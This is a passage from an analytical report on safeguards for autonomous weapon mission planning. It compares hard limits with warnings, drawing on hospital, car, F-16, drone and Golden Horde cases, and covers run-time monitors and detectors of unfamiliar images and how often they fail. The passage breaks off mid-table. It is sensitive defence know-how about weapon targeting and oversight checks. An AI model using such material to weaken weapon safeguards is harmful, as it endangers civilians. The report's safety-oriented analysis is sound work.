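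If a limit can be overridden, the request goes to a commander, and the screen should show the evidence for each failed setting. For dusk, the evidence might be that the recogniser missed a third of the tanks in a few trials with the sun at 5° but attacked nothing else. A commander could reasonably accept that for a mission against tanks in open country. Nobody has tested the recogniser on lorries, so the commander would have no evidence to weigh. Under the Department of Defense directive, a modified weapon needs a new senior review if its intended targets differ substantially from those already approved, so a commander in the field probably shouldn't be able to lift the limit on target type.

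If the warning requires a reason, the planner might type "ammunition convoy expected after 7 pm". This is a good reason to attack the convoy, but it doesn't explain how the recogniser would tell a military lorry from a farmer's. The form should ask why the planner expects the recogniser to work in these conditions. Many planners would have no answer, and some might then change the plan.

If the tool only gives a warning, the planner can read that the target class, terrain and light are all outside the tested conditions and still go ahead. The weapon then searches a junction at dusk for a type of vehicle it has never been shown to recognise.

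For this mission, a hard limit on the target class and overridable limits on the terrain and light seem best. The planner can't get evidence about lorries just by thinking about the mission, but someone who knows the area may have good reasons to accept a slightly lower sun or a road that is closed to civilians.

### How each design can fail

Hard limits are most harmful when the envelope is too tight. For example, testers might have set the sun's minimum height at 10° only because the test range closed in the late afternoon. The recogniser might work well at 8°, but the tool would refuse every mission with the sun that low, and units might turn to less accurate weapons. The tool should therefore record the missions it refuses, to help testers decide which conditions to test next.

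A limit can also be wrong by allowing too much. The Department of Defense guide gives the example of an unmanned system that used the wrong no-fire area and fired into its own structure. A hard limit built on a bad map would likewise allow dangerous missions, and planners might trust it more than a warning.

Planners may enter false conditions to get a mission through. They can't easily falsify the time of sunset, but they can choose an optimistic forecast or enter "no smoke expected" without asking anyone. The temptation is greatest with a hard limit, because planners have no honest way to proceed. The tool can reduce the temptation by taking forecasts directly from the weather service. After the mission, reviewers can compare the recorded assumptions with the actual conditions. One wrong forecast may be bad luck, but if a unit's forecasts are always better than the weather turns out to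 be, its planners are probably choosing them to get missions through.

Overrides can become routine. If each overridden mission has a 10% chance of a false attack, there is about a 35% chance of flying ten in a row without one. A commander with that record could easily conclude that the tested limits are too cautious. The true record may be worse, because if a weapon has no video link, its unit may not know what it hit. Units therefore need to investigate a sample of overridden missions, including those that seemed to succeed.

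How the military counts overrides also matters. *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD* describes a proposal for reporting incidents in which, among other things, an AI system "operates outside approved guardrails". An authorised override might not count, since someone approved it. Counting every override as an incident might lead people to enter a false forecast instead of requesting an override, but if none counted, a pattern of careless approvals could go unnoticed. To address both problems, the military could report the number of overrides separately from incidents.

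Written reasons can become routine too. Planners may paste in the same sentence each time, especially if nobody reads it. Planners who see a plain warning on most missions will probably stop noticing it, although estimating how quickly would require evidence from other fields.

With every design, people may take the tool's approval as proof that an attack is lawful. The tool checks only whether the recogniser should work and whether the expected number of mistakes is below a cap. It doesn't check whether the tanks' crews are trying to surrender, or whether the harm to people nearby would be excessive. Being inside or outside the envelope doesn't by itself make a mission lawful or unlawful.

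Arkin's group did try to write the laws of war into software, and another of their simulations shows how much the result depends on what people enter. In it, the drone found an enemy convoy near a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor selected an attack that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. It permitted this because the researchers had entered a table of how much harm to accept for a target of that importance, using values they had made up for the demonstration.

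A planning tool that checks missions only against tested conditions should avoid words such as "approved" or "authorised". A message such as "Within tested conditions. Legal review not included." would be accurate, and the mission file could require a separate signature from whoever made the legal decision.

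## What other fields have learned about hard limits and warnings

Hospitals, carmakers, air forces and drone manufacturers have all had to choose between blocking a risky action and warning about it. Hospitals have the best evidence, because researchers there can randomly assign some staff to get a block and others to get something milder. The evidence from roads and aircraft comes mostly from crashes and rescues, which show how one design performed but rarely how the alternative would have performed in the same situation.

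### A hospital trial of a nearly hard stop

Hospital doctors often order drugs through software that checks each order for dangerous doses and combinations. A soft stop shows a message, and the doctor can continue after acknowledging it. A hard stop blocks the order, but the literature review *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* explains that some hard stops allow the order once the user has consulted an expert such as a pharmacist. Those hard stops are close to overridable limits.

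The most useful trial for weapons planning tested a hard limit on prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. At the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, pharmacists already phoned clinicians who ordered the two together, but some clinicians still went ahead. Strom and Schinnar's team randomly assigned nearly 2,000 resident doctors and nurse practitioners at two hospitals to either an alert that blocked the order or the usual phone calls (*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, 2011).

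The alert described the combination as "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. Clinicians could still get an order through by phoning the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent one type of pneumonia, a reason they gave only seven times.

The team counted a response as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians responded successfully to 57% of the 194 alerts. In the other group, the software recorded 148 orders that would have set off the alert, and clinicians did not reorder the drug after 13.5% of them. Strom and Schinnar report an 88% reduction in reordering, but that is the reduction in the odds. The share of orders that clinicians repeated was about half as large in the alert group, at 43% compared with 86.5%.

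The effect is large, but it comes from fewer people than the size of the trial suggests. Only 100 clinicians triggered the alert or would have triggered it, many of them several times. The ten-minute measure may also favour the alert, because a pharmacist's phone call could have changed a clinician's mind after the ten minutes had passed. The alert worked best in the first three months, and its effect then declined steadily, though the two groups still differed at the end.

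The university's ethics board stopped the trial after about six of the planned seven months because four patients in the alert group had gone without treatment they needed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it to prevent infection. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. The four patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. Before the trial, the board had been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether withholding it from the control group was ethical.

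Nobody knows whether the alert did more good than harm, because the team had not worked out how many bleeds it prevented.

The trial is good evidence that a block changes what trained people do even when they have already heard about the risk, which is roughly a planner's position. Clinicians with an urgent case could override the block just by phoning the pharmacy, yet four of the 52 patients affected by the alert went without a drug. Planners might likewise drop a good mission instead of asking a commander to approve it. The Pennsylvania team found its four cases by looking for them every month, and a military would have to review refused missions in the same way.

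Weapons planners have a stronger motive than hospital staff to work around a hard stop. In a hospital, the patient bears the risk whether staff obey the stop or override it. In weapons planning, a refused mission mostly harms the planner's own side, while a mistaken attack mostly harms civilians.

According to HCPLive, Strom concluded that hospitals should use hard alerts "extremely judiciously" and only where there is no alternative. His example was an order to give a pregnant woman isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects. For a planning tool, the nearest equivalents are a recogniser that has changed since it was tested and a target type it is known to fail on.

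### Warnings that demand an answer

The same group also tested a milder design in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010). The trial covered orders for warfarin together with anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen, another combination that can cause bleeding. One group of clinicians got an alert they had to answer, and the other got the passive alert that came with the software.

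Requiring clinicians to respond to an alert did not make them less likely to reorder. They held back after 25% of the alerts that required a response and 28% of the passive ones.

This is discouraging for a planning tool that lets a mission go ahead once the planner has typed a reason. A written reason might still help if planners expect a superior to read it and ask questions. But the two trials together suggest that the block produced the effect in the warfarin and antibiotic trial, and that a little extra typing would not have been enough. The comparison is loose because the trials used different drug pairs and control groups.

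### Why people stop reading warnings

Clinicians override between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts, according to research cited in a systematic review, *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*. Many of these overrides are reasonable, because researchers have generally found that about half of the alerts or fewer are clinically relevant. But people who see too many irrelevant warnings can start to dismiss the important ones too, which is known as alert fatigue.

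A planning tool could easily have this problem. Suppose that 20 out of every 1,000 missions would end in a false attack. The tool gives warnings for 16 of them and for about a quarter of the other 980, which are slightly outside the tested conditions too. Planners see 261 warnings, but only 16 of them (6%) come before a false attack. A planner who dismissed every warning would seem to be right 94% of the time. If engineers tested more conditions and the tool gave warnings for only 5% of the harmless missions, about a quarter of the warnings would come before a false attack.

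Planners may barely notice even that improvement. When one provider's prescribing software stopped showing drug interaction alerts of intermediate severity, the number of orders that set off an interaction alert fell by more than two-thirds. Clinicians accepted the remaining alerts nearly twice as often, but the rate rose only from about 2% to 4%. People who have learned to ignore a type of message may keep ignoring it after it becomes rarer.

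Hard stops have a better record. In a 2018 review by Powers and colleagues at Yale, 11 of the 15 studies that measured the delivery of care found that hard stops improved it, as did half of the studies that measured patients' health, according to HealthITAnalytics. A 2025 review, *The role of electronic health records systems in de-implementing low-value care*, found favourable results in only 12 of 28 studies that used alerts to discourage unnecessary tests and treatment. The reviews cover different tasks, and persuading a doctor to skip a needless scan may be harder than preventing a dangerous order. In the review of hard stops, patients' health improved less often than the delivery of care, so a planning tool that changes what planners do will not necessarily reduce false attacks by as much.

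Hard stops can also make the information people enter less accurate. TechTarget's account of the Yale review describes a compulsory pain assessment that doctors disliked. Many took the fastest way through it, even when that left "inaccurate and contradictory clinical documentation" in the patient's record. Planners in a hurry could treat a question about smoke or camouflage nets the same way. One hospital attributed its staff's acceptance of hard stops to how rarely they appeared, which is an argument for blocking only a few kinds of mission.

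Some alerts are wrong because the software lacks information. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* reports a pilot trial of warnings about newer blood thinners in which 16 of 243 alerts were false because of incomplete data. If a hard limit had the same error rate, about one in 15 of its refusals would be wrong. Data from a war zone are likely to be worse than a hospital's, so the software should show the planner which map or forecast it relied on when it refuses a mission.

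### Dose limits on infusion pumps

An infusion pump delivers a drug into a vein at a rate that a nurse sets. "Smart" pumps contain a library of drugs with dose limits for each. If the dose exceeds a soft limit, the nurse can confirm it and continue. If it exceeds a hard limit, the pump will not run until the nurse changes the dose. This is perhaps the closest match in medicine to a planning tool, because a person enters settings and software checks them against stored limits.

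In a trial published in 2005, Jeffrey Rothschild and colleagues switched the dose checks on infusion pumps on and off for set periods in units that cared for heart surgery patients. Serious medication errors did not fall significantly when the checks were on. Nurses often bypassed the drug library, and unless they selected a drug from it, the pump had no limits to check the dose against.

A mission planning tool would have the same gap if it offered a target class such as "other vehicle", or a manual mode that let urgent missions bypass the tested limits. The limits have to apply to every way of producing a mission file.

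Hospitals can also set two limits on one scale in the pumps, with the soft limit near the edge of normal doses and the hard limit much further out, where the most likely explanation is a typing error. Similarly, if testers had validated a recogniser with the sun at least 10° above the horizon, the planning tool could require a commander's approval between 5° and 10° and refuse anything lower. The exact position of the hard limit would then matter less, because few missions worth flying would come close to it.

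### Cars that stay on the map and cars that warn

General Motors' Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, but only on roads the company has mapped. Elsewhere, the driver cannot switch it on. Tesla relied much more on telling drivers where to use its Autopilot system, which steers and keeps a set distance from the car ahead while the driver watches the road.

The weakness of that approach became clear after a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry's trailer near Williston, Florida, in May 2016, killing the Tesla's driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported on the crash in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). Tesla had warned owners not to use Autopilot on roads with occasional intersections, like this one. But the software still allowed automated steering there at up to 90 mph, PropertyCasualty360 (2017) reports. According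 to KQED, the driver had his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37.5 minutes that the system was steering.

According to Fortune (2017), the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that Tesla had let the driver use the system "outside of the environment for which it was designed". The board recommended that carmakers add safeguards that confine such systems to suitable conditions, and Sumwalt suggested using GPS maps. This is much like checking a weapon's search area against a validity envelope.

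Tesla kept relying mainly on warnings, and the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, later examined the results. In NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), investigators analysed 956 crashes and set aside 489, mostly because there was too little information, another driver was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. They sorted the rest into three groups:

| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
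| The front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to react to | 211 |
| The Tesla left a road with poor grip, such as a wet one | 145 |
| The Tesla left the road after the driver switched off the steering by accident | 111 |

The regulator found at least 13 fatal crashes involving apparent and foreseeable misuse of Autopilot. It concluded that the system made drivers more confident because it was easy to switch on and did so much of the driving, while its controls did too little to keep them attentive. A recogniser that has worked well on earlier missions could make planners similarly confident about a new one.

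Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023, although it did not agree with the regulator's analysis. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) states that the steering feature was intended for motorways and similar roads unless drivers used it with a separate feature for city streets. The remedy was a software update that made alerts more prominent, added checks on drivers who used the feature on other roads, and suspended use of the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The update discouraged use outside the intended roads but did not block it.

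Almost every car got the update (2,007,492 of 2,031,220, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026)). But in April 2024, after 20 more crashes and its own preliminary tests, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. Part of the update applied only if the owner opted in, and the driver could easily reverse it, according to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). The 20 crashes show that some crashes of the same kinds continued, but they don't show that the update failed, because that would require comparing their number with the distance drivers covered on Autopilot.

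None of this proves that Super Cruise's design is safer overall. Its drivers use it on easier roads, so a simple comparison of crash rates would be misleading. A road map would also have missed many of the 145 crashes on slippery roads, because the weather was often the problem.

Warnings can also fail when the software can't tell that conditions have become bad. NHTSA (2026) describes crashes in which Tesla's more advanced driving system did not detect that glare, dust or something similar had impaired its cameras, or alerted the driver only just before impact. A check before launch leaves time to change the plan, but it depends on a forecast of conditions.

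### Speed limiters that drivers can override

Speed limiters allow a more direct comparison of warnings and hard limits, because a car can respond to the same speed limit by beeping or by cutting power. Oliver Carsten and Fergus Tate estimated in 2005 that an advisory system would prevent about 10% of injury accidents in Britain, and a compulsory limiter about 20%. They based these figures on a model linking speed to accidents, not on crash counts.

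A British trial led by researchers at the University of Leeds fitted the cars of 79 drivers with a speed limiter that was a compromise between a hard limit and a warning. It held the car to the speed limit unless the driver overrode it. Speeding fell, but the drivers who most needed the limiter also tended to override it most.

For a planning tool, this suggests that the average number of overrides isn't very informative. If one unit accounts for most of them, the average can look acceptable even though the limit has no effect on the missions that worry testers most. It would also be a mistake to give a unit easier access to overrides just because it asks for them often.

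### A road that closed overnight

Waymo's driverless cars have no driver to warn, so the company has to decide in advance where and when they may drive. On 20 April 2026, one of its cars detected flood water on a 40 mph road, slowed down, but still drove into it. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to bar its cars from faster roads at places and times with a high risk of flooding. This hard limit protected people while engineers worked on a permanent fix, which was still unfinished more than two weeks later, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

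Roadworks were harder. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix that April in which Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software, improved its procedures for identifying planned closures, and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

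On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and that the company then paused freeway rides everywhere it offered them. Waymo said the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions. Later that month, the company issued a new recall over closed lanes while it was still developing the remedy, according to The Machine Record.

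A check against a list of approved roads would have passed all of these trips, because the freeways were approved and only certain lanes or ramps had closed. A search area could pass in the same way if the land-cover map shows open farmland but people fleeing a nearby town have set up camp there since the last survey. The tool can reduce this risk by blocking missions that rely on an old map and requiring another check if the launch is delayed, but it can't detect a camp that the map doesn't show.

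The seven cars in the Bay Area also show how weapons with the same recogniser could make linked errors. The cars ran the same software and entered closed lanes on the same day.

### When software takes control

The US Air Force has gone furthest towards letting software overrule a person. F-16s already had warnings for pilots who were about to hit the ground, but a warning can't help a pilot who has passed out during a hard turn, and may not help one who is disoriented or concentrating on a target. In 2014, the Air Force began fitting the aircraft with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which compares the predicted flight path with a digital terrain map. If a crash is imminent, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot.

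The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots. The evidence for this is stronger than for most safety devices, because the flight data record where each aircraft was heading when the software took over. Calculating a success rate would also require counting the crashes that the system failed to prevent.

The designers worked hard to keep the system from interfering with normal flying. It acts so late that an alert pilot would almost always have pulled up already, and pilots can override it. Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, and they would have switched it off if it kept pulling them away from the ground.

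A planning tool can't match this precision when it checks whether a recogniser will work. The F-16 is a better model for checks that need only physics and maps, such as whether a missile's search pattern crosses the edge of the permitted area. It also shows that a warning is useful only if someone can act on it.

### DJI's return to warnings

For years, drones made by the Chinese company DJI would not take off in some restricted areas, such as those around major airports, unless the pilot unlocked the area first. DJI ended this in the United States in January 2025. It replaced its own map with data from the Federal Aviation Administration and turned most former no-fly zones into warnings that pilots can dismiss.

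DJI argued that operators are responsible for their flights, and that authorities now had better ways to enforce the rules because US regulations require most drones to broadcast their identity and position. The old flight blocks had also hindered people with permission to fly, including emergency services. Critics replied that the blocks had prevented a lot of careless flying. They also disliked the timing, because a small drone had hit an aircraft fighting wildfires in Los Angeles only days earlier.

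It is hard to tell whether the change made flying more dangerous. The FAA receives more than 100 reports a month of drones near airports, but witnesses can rarely identify the model, let alone know whether the pilot dismissed a warning. The number of drones and the enforcement of the rules have also changed.

DJI's argument works only if someone can trace the pilot afterwards. A military that relied on warnings in the same way would have to find out what each weapon hit, which is difficult without a video link.

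The reason about permission is stronger. DJI's software had the airport's location but often had no record that air traffic control had approved the flight. A hard limit is a poor choice when the decision depends on a fact that people routinely have and the software lacks, such as that everyone has left a town. But a report that a town is empty can be wrong, so a second person should check it.

Users in wartime have also removed these blocks from civilian drones. People who believe their lives depend on a flight will not respect a restriction designed for hobbyists. A military could at least order its members to leave the limits in a planning tool alone, but it may want to remove them too.

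### How weapons planning compares

The table compares the fields on four points that affect the choice between refusing and warning.

| Field | How certain the limit is | Cost of a wrong refusal | Time available | Adapting opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug orders | Varies; many alerts are irrelevant to the patient | Delayed or missed treatment | Usually minutes or hours | No |
| Partly automated cars | High for mapped roads, lower for weather | The driver has to steer | Plenty before switching on, seconds afterwards | No |
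| Driverless cars | High for permanent roads, low for temporary closures | A slower route or no ride | Plenty before the trip, seconds on the road | No |
| F-16 ground avoidance | Very high | A brief interruption to the flight | About a second | Not for the terrain |
| Small drones | High for the boundary, low for whether the pilot has permission | Delayed work, sometimes in an emergency | Usually minutes | Some users evade blocks |
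| Autonomous weapons planning | High for the software version, lower for untested conditions | A lost target, possibly lives | Minutes to hours, less for a moving target | Yes |

The consequences of blocking an action depend on the alternatives. If Super Cruise won't switch on, little is lost because the driver can steer. In the Pennsylvania trial, some patients had no adequate substitute for the drug. The consequences of blocking a mission likewise depend on what else the unit can use, which might be a drone whose operator approves each strike or only unguided shelling.

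Most planning allows time to get a second opinion instead of relying on an automatic decision. A planner working an hour before launch can usually reach a commander. The F-16 is an exception because it has about a second to act and its pilot may be unconscious, so there is nobody to ask. The hard case is a convoy that will be gone in ten minutes, when a slow approval process has the same effect as a hard limit, even though nobody chose to set one. Commanders could prepare for this by deciding in advance which limits they would lift and on what evidence.

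None of these fields offers much guidance about opponents. Warfarin and the hills an F-16 might hit don't change in response to safety rules, but an enemy can. An enemy who works out that a weapon never searches near houses has a reason to keep vehicles there, and commanders will then come under pressure to loosen the limit where civilians live. The enemy can also change its camouflage, so a limit that worked well in its first month could block the wrong missions by the sixth, even if every planner obeyed it.

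## Keeping the limits in force from planning station to weapon

A hard limit in the planning tool stops it from producing a bad mission file, but doesn't control what happens to a file that passes. Suppose a daytime mission over farmland is inside the validity envelope at noon. A technician then installs a retrained recogniser, the launch slips by three hours, and someone sends the weapon a new search area in flight. The tool's check was correct, but the weapon is now searching outside its tested conditions.

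### Where the link can break

*Mission Re-Planning for Standoff Weapons*, a 1997 conference paper by Henne and Baker, describes how mission data reached American air-launched weapons. The planning software wrote the planner's decisions to a tape or cartridge, which somebody carried to the aircraft. The cartridge then loaded waypoints and weapon settings automatically. Newer systems may use a network instead, but the file still passes through several computers.

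Errors can arise at export, when the planning software converts the planner's settings into the weapon's format. It may round a coordinate or drop a field that an older weapon doesn't recognise. If the missing field is the end of the time window, the weapon may search until its fuel runs out.

A crew may load yesterday's file or load the right file into the wrong weapon. Henne and Baker note that support crews prepare the weapons while planners are still working, so the software in a weapon may change after the planner has checked it.

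A late launch changes the light and makes the forecast older. The weapon may also go to a different target, since nearly all the missions that Henne and Baker describe had a secondary target in case the main one was out of reach or already destroyed. The tool has to check both.

Changes in flight are harder to control. Commanders may want to redirect a weapon because of weather, enemy defences or a new priority, and planners must then repeat much the same process in far less time. Britton, Manchanda and Salmond of the British defence company QinetiQ explain in their 2005 paper, *Close Integration of Weapon and Targeting Sensors*, that if an update arrives too early, a moving target may have left the search area before the weapon gets there, and if it arrives too late, the weapon has already flown past. The short interval between the two leaves little time to check the new plan, and people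 in a hurry may skip the check.

If the weapon loses contact, nobody can tell it that civilians have arrived. A weapon designed to continue until someone stops it will then carry on with an outdated plan. In a safer design, permission to attack expires unless someone renews it, although jamming would then also end some missions that were still valid.

### Golden Horde

Golden Horde was a US Air Force programme in which bombs shared information and divided up targets after release. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) added a radio, a processor and a seeker that finds GPS jammers to the Small Diameter Bomb, a guided glide bomb. Planners preloaded constraints called rules of engagement, a term that usually means orders to people about when they may use force. According to AFRL's fact sheet *Golden Horde Colosseum*, these rules set out what the bombs could and could not do, and what should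 happen if they found no acceptable option. AFRL classed the bombs as semi-autonomous because a person had already selected the targets or target groups.

The bombs also carried a "playbook" of ways to cooperate. Scott writes in *AFRL completes first Golden Horde collaborative weapon demonstration* that the system could choose only from these plays and that it "cannot violate" its rules of engagement.

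In the first test, on 15 December 2020, an F-16 released two of the bombs. AFRL reports that they made contact with each other, detected a GPS jammer, determined from their rules that it was not the highest-priority target, and then identified the two highest-priority targets. But because of an "improper weapon software load", the new target locations never reached the navigation system, and the bombs struck a preset fail-safe point. Inside Defense reported the following month that AFRL was fixing its software processes. Neither account explains what was wrong with the load.

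The later tests went better, after AFRL corrected the software and checked it in hardware-in-the-loop simulations, which connect real weapon hardware to a simulated flight. On 19 February 2021, four bombs found a target that appeared during the test, followed their rules and struck several targets at coordinated times, according to AFRL. On 25 May, two F-16s released six bombs over White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. This time a ground station sent the bombs a new high-priority target in flight, AFRL (2021) reports. The bombs hit every planned target, according to Eglin Air Force Base's *Golden Horde completes final test flight*.

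The first test shows that one part of a weapon can reach the right decision without the rest acting on it. The result was harmless because the lost message was an order to attack a new target. If it had been an order to call off an attack, the same kind of fault could have been deadly. The wrong load also got past every check before a closely supervised test of two bombs, so a unit preparing dozens in wartime would probably make similar mistakes.

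The fail-safe point worked on a test range, but in a war somebody would have to choose an empty place for it and make sure the place was still empty.

The tests provide much less evidence that preloaded rules can restrain a weapon. In its accounts, the Air Force doesn't mention offering the bombs a forbidden target or sending them an update that broke a rule. If every target was allowed, the bombs could have followed their rules without the rules ever stopping anything. Even if all ten bombs in the later tests had rejected a forbidden target, the true rejection rate could have been as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. The rules concerned targets and priorities, and nothing in the accounts suggests they also covered the conditions in which a recogniser had been tested.

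AFRL then moved from flight demonstrations to a simulation environment called the Colosseum, and cancelled planned flights with decoys.

### Matching versions and signing files

The mission file should contain fingerprints of the validity envelope, the recogniser and the other weapon software that the plan was based on. The weapon can calculate fingerprints of what it holds at loading and again just before launch, and block the launch if any of them differ. This check might have caught the wrong load in 2020, but only if somebody had recorded the right combination of software beforehand.

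A digital signature protects the file. The planning tool uses a secret key to calculate a code from the file, and the weapon uses a matching public key to check it. If anyone changes even a single coordinate, the check fails. A checksum is a simpler code that detects accidental damage, but someone who edits the file can calculate a new checksum to match.

A valid signature shows where a file came from and that nobody has changed it since it was signed. It doesn't show that the file is current or that the mission is safe, because a tool working from a bad map can still sign an unsafe mission. The signed data should therefore include an expiry time, the weapon's serial number and a mission number that the weapon accepts only once. Only the software that runs the check should be able to sign, since a planner who could get a signature some other way could bypass a hard limit.

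Updates sent to a weapon in flight need the same protection. The weapon could accept any authenticated message that cancels the mission, shrinks the search area or shortens the time window. It should accept a message that expands the area, extends the window or adds a target class only if the message comes with a new file that has passed the full check. The update in the May 2021 test came from outside the group of bombs, and AFRL doesn't say whether anyone checked the new target against the limits.

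### What the weapon does when a check fails

NASA requires safety-critical software to start, and restart, in a known safe state. For a weapon, that would mean the recogniser can't trigger an attack until every check has passed. If the computer restarts in flight, the weapon should have to pass the checks again before it can attack.

The safest default depends on who is at risk. NASA's *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles* (2024) describes software that can destroy a rocket that goes off course. On an uncrewed rocket, designers would generally rather risk destroying the rocket unnecessarily than risk failing to destroy it when needed, because the software is there to protect the public. With a crew on board, the software must be able to tolerate a fault without destroying the rocket.

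A loitering munition has no crew, which favours ending the mission when in doubt, but its warhead still has to come down somewhere. Brimstone destroys itself at a set distance, and a drone with enough fuel could fly to an empty area before coming down. The US directive also allows a weapon to request operator input before continuing, which requires a working link. The planning tool should check any default action as carefully as the search area, including the ground the weapon would fly over to carry it out.

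### Run-time assurance

Testing before use can't cover every situation a learned system will meet in the open world. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) therefore recommends also using run-time assurance, in which simple, trusted software watches a complex system and steps in when needed. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual parts: a primary controller that does the job, a monitor that checks whether its next action is safe, and a backup that takes over if it isn't. The F-16's ground-collision system works this way, with the pilot as the primary controller.

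Engineers don't have to verify the monitor again each time they change the primary controller. This would be useful for weapons whose models soldiers retrain in the field. Retraining the recogniser makes its earlier test results out of date, but a monitor that keeps the weapon inside its search area would still work.

The monitor has to act before the weapon reaches a limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph, which hasn't hit anything yet but can no longer stop. For an aircraft in a level turn, the turning radius is

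r = v² / (g × tan φ)

where v is the speed, g is gravity and φ is the bank angle. A drone that flies at 180 km/h and banks at 30° has a turning radius of about 440 m. If it is heading straight for the boundary, it must start turning at least that far away, plus a margin for wind and delays.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested this kind of monitor on a modified F-16 in September 2024. Their software gradually blends the pilot's commands with a safe manoeuvre as the aircraft nears a limit. In one test, the pilot tried to fly above a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then below a floor of 18,700 feet. In others, the pilot repeatedly turned towards a forbidden area. The aircraft stayed within its altitude limits and out of the forbidden area, and the software completed all 14 tests. However, the aircraft exceeded its g-force limit by fractions of a g because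 it responded differently from the simplified model in the software. The researchers suggest that a safety margin could prevent this.

NASA has also flown a monitor on small drones. Ancel (2022) describes software, independent of the autopilot, that predicts when a drone will break a constraint and selects from a set of backup actions. It reports what it detects to the remote pilot.

These monitors work because position, speed and altitude are easy to measure. It is much harder to build a simple monitor that can check whether an object is a tank. If simple software could do that reliably, the weapon wouldn't need a complex recogniser. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) call the limited performance of safety monitors "a major bottleneck", even for self-driving cars.

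### Detecting unfamiliar images

A monitor can check the image instead of the recogniser's answer, and block an attack if the image doesn't resemble those used in training. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, tested this idea on radar images of military vehicles. Two of the five researchers work at the Air Force laboratory's munitions directorate, which also worked on Golden Horde.

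They trained networks on simulated radar images with heavy noise added. Their detector measured how far the network's internal description of each new image was from that of the nearest training example. They set the detector's threshold to flag about 1% of familiar images. The table gives the range for the four networks they studied most closely.

| Test images | Flagged as unfamiliar | Vehicle correctly identified |
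|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise as in training | 1–2% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without the noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real, from similar angles | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, from a steeper angle | 82–96% | 26–81% |
| Photographs of small objects, and random noise | 100% | Not applicable |

The detector caught images that had nothing to do with the task, but it was a poor guide to whether the network would identify a vehicle correctly. It flagged most of the noise-free simulated images, which the networks handled very well. It flagged fewer of the real images from similar angles, although the networks did worse on them. The networks misidentified between 8% and 24% of the real images it accepted. The steeper-angle test used only 114 images of two vehicle types, so those results are less certain.

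Combining different monitors doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tried three monitors on software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One checked the aircraft's position and angles against the specified approach. Another compared the image's brightness and three other properties with those of the training images. The third looked for unusual activity inside the network.

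Without monitors, the network made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 images. With all three monitors, errors got through on 10.5% of the images, but the monitors also wrongly rejected 31.1% of all images. They stopped 48% of the images the network got wrong and 39% of those it got right. Of the images they accepted, the network still got 17.7% wrong, which is not much better than its error rate without monitors. A weapon with similar monitors would attack much less often, but each attack would be almost as likely to be a mistake.

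The results also varied with the kind of disturbance. In the thickest simulated fog, the image-property monitor let errors through on only 1.2% of images. But it rejected 95% of the images, even though the network was right on 71%. With a medium blur like frosted glass, the network was wrong on 39% of images, and the same monitor caught less than a sixth of those errors.

Error rates are high in other tests too. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares established detectors set to accept 95% of familiar images. On average, ten of them also accepted between 42% and 72% of unfamiliar ones. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which covers software that learns to control machines, the best detector raised false alarms on 37.8% of normal data when set to catch 95% of anomalies.

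Even a low false alarm rate adds up over a long search. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of images, a weapon that checks 60 independent images has a 45% chance of at least one false alarm. A single alarm should therefore block an attack on that object without ending the mission. If alarms continue, the conditions have probably changed and the weapon should stop searching.

An alert from a detector of unfamiliar images is a useful extra reason to hold fire. The lack of an alert shouldn't be a reason to approve a mission outside the validity envelope, because the recogniser can still misidentify an image that looks familiar. Learned detectors also need their own testing. Christensen and colleagues left them out of their method because each would need its own set of operating conditions.

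### Checking in the tool, the weapon or both

The planning tool and the weapon catch different problems.

| Problem | Check only in the planning tool | Check only in the weapon |
|---|---|---|
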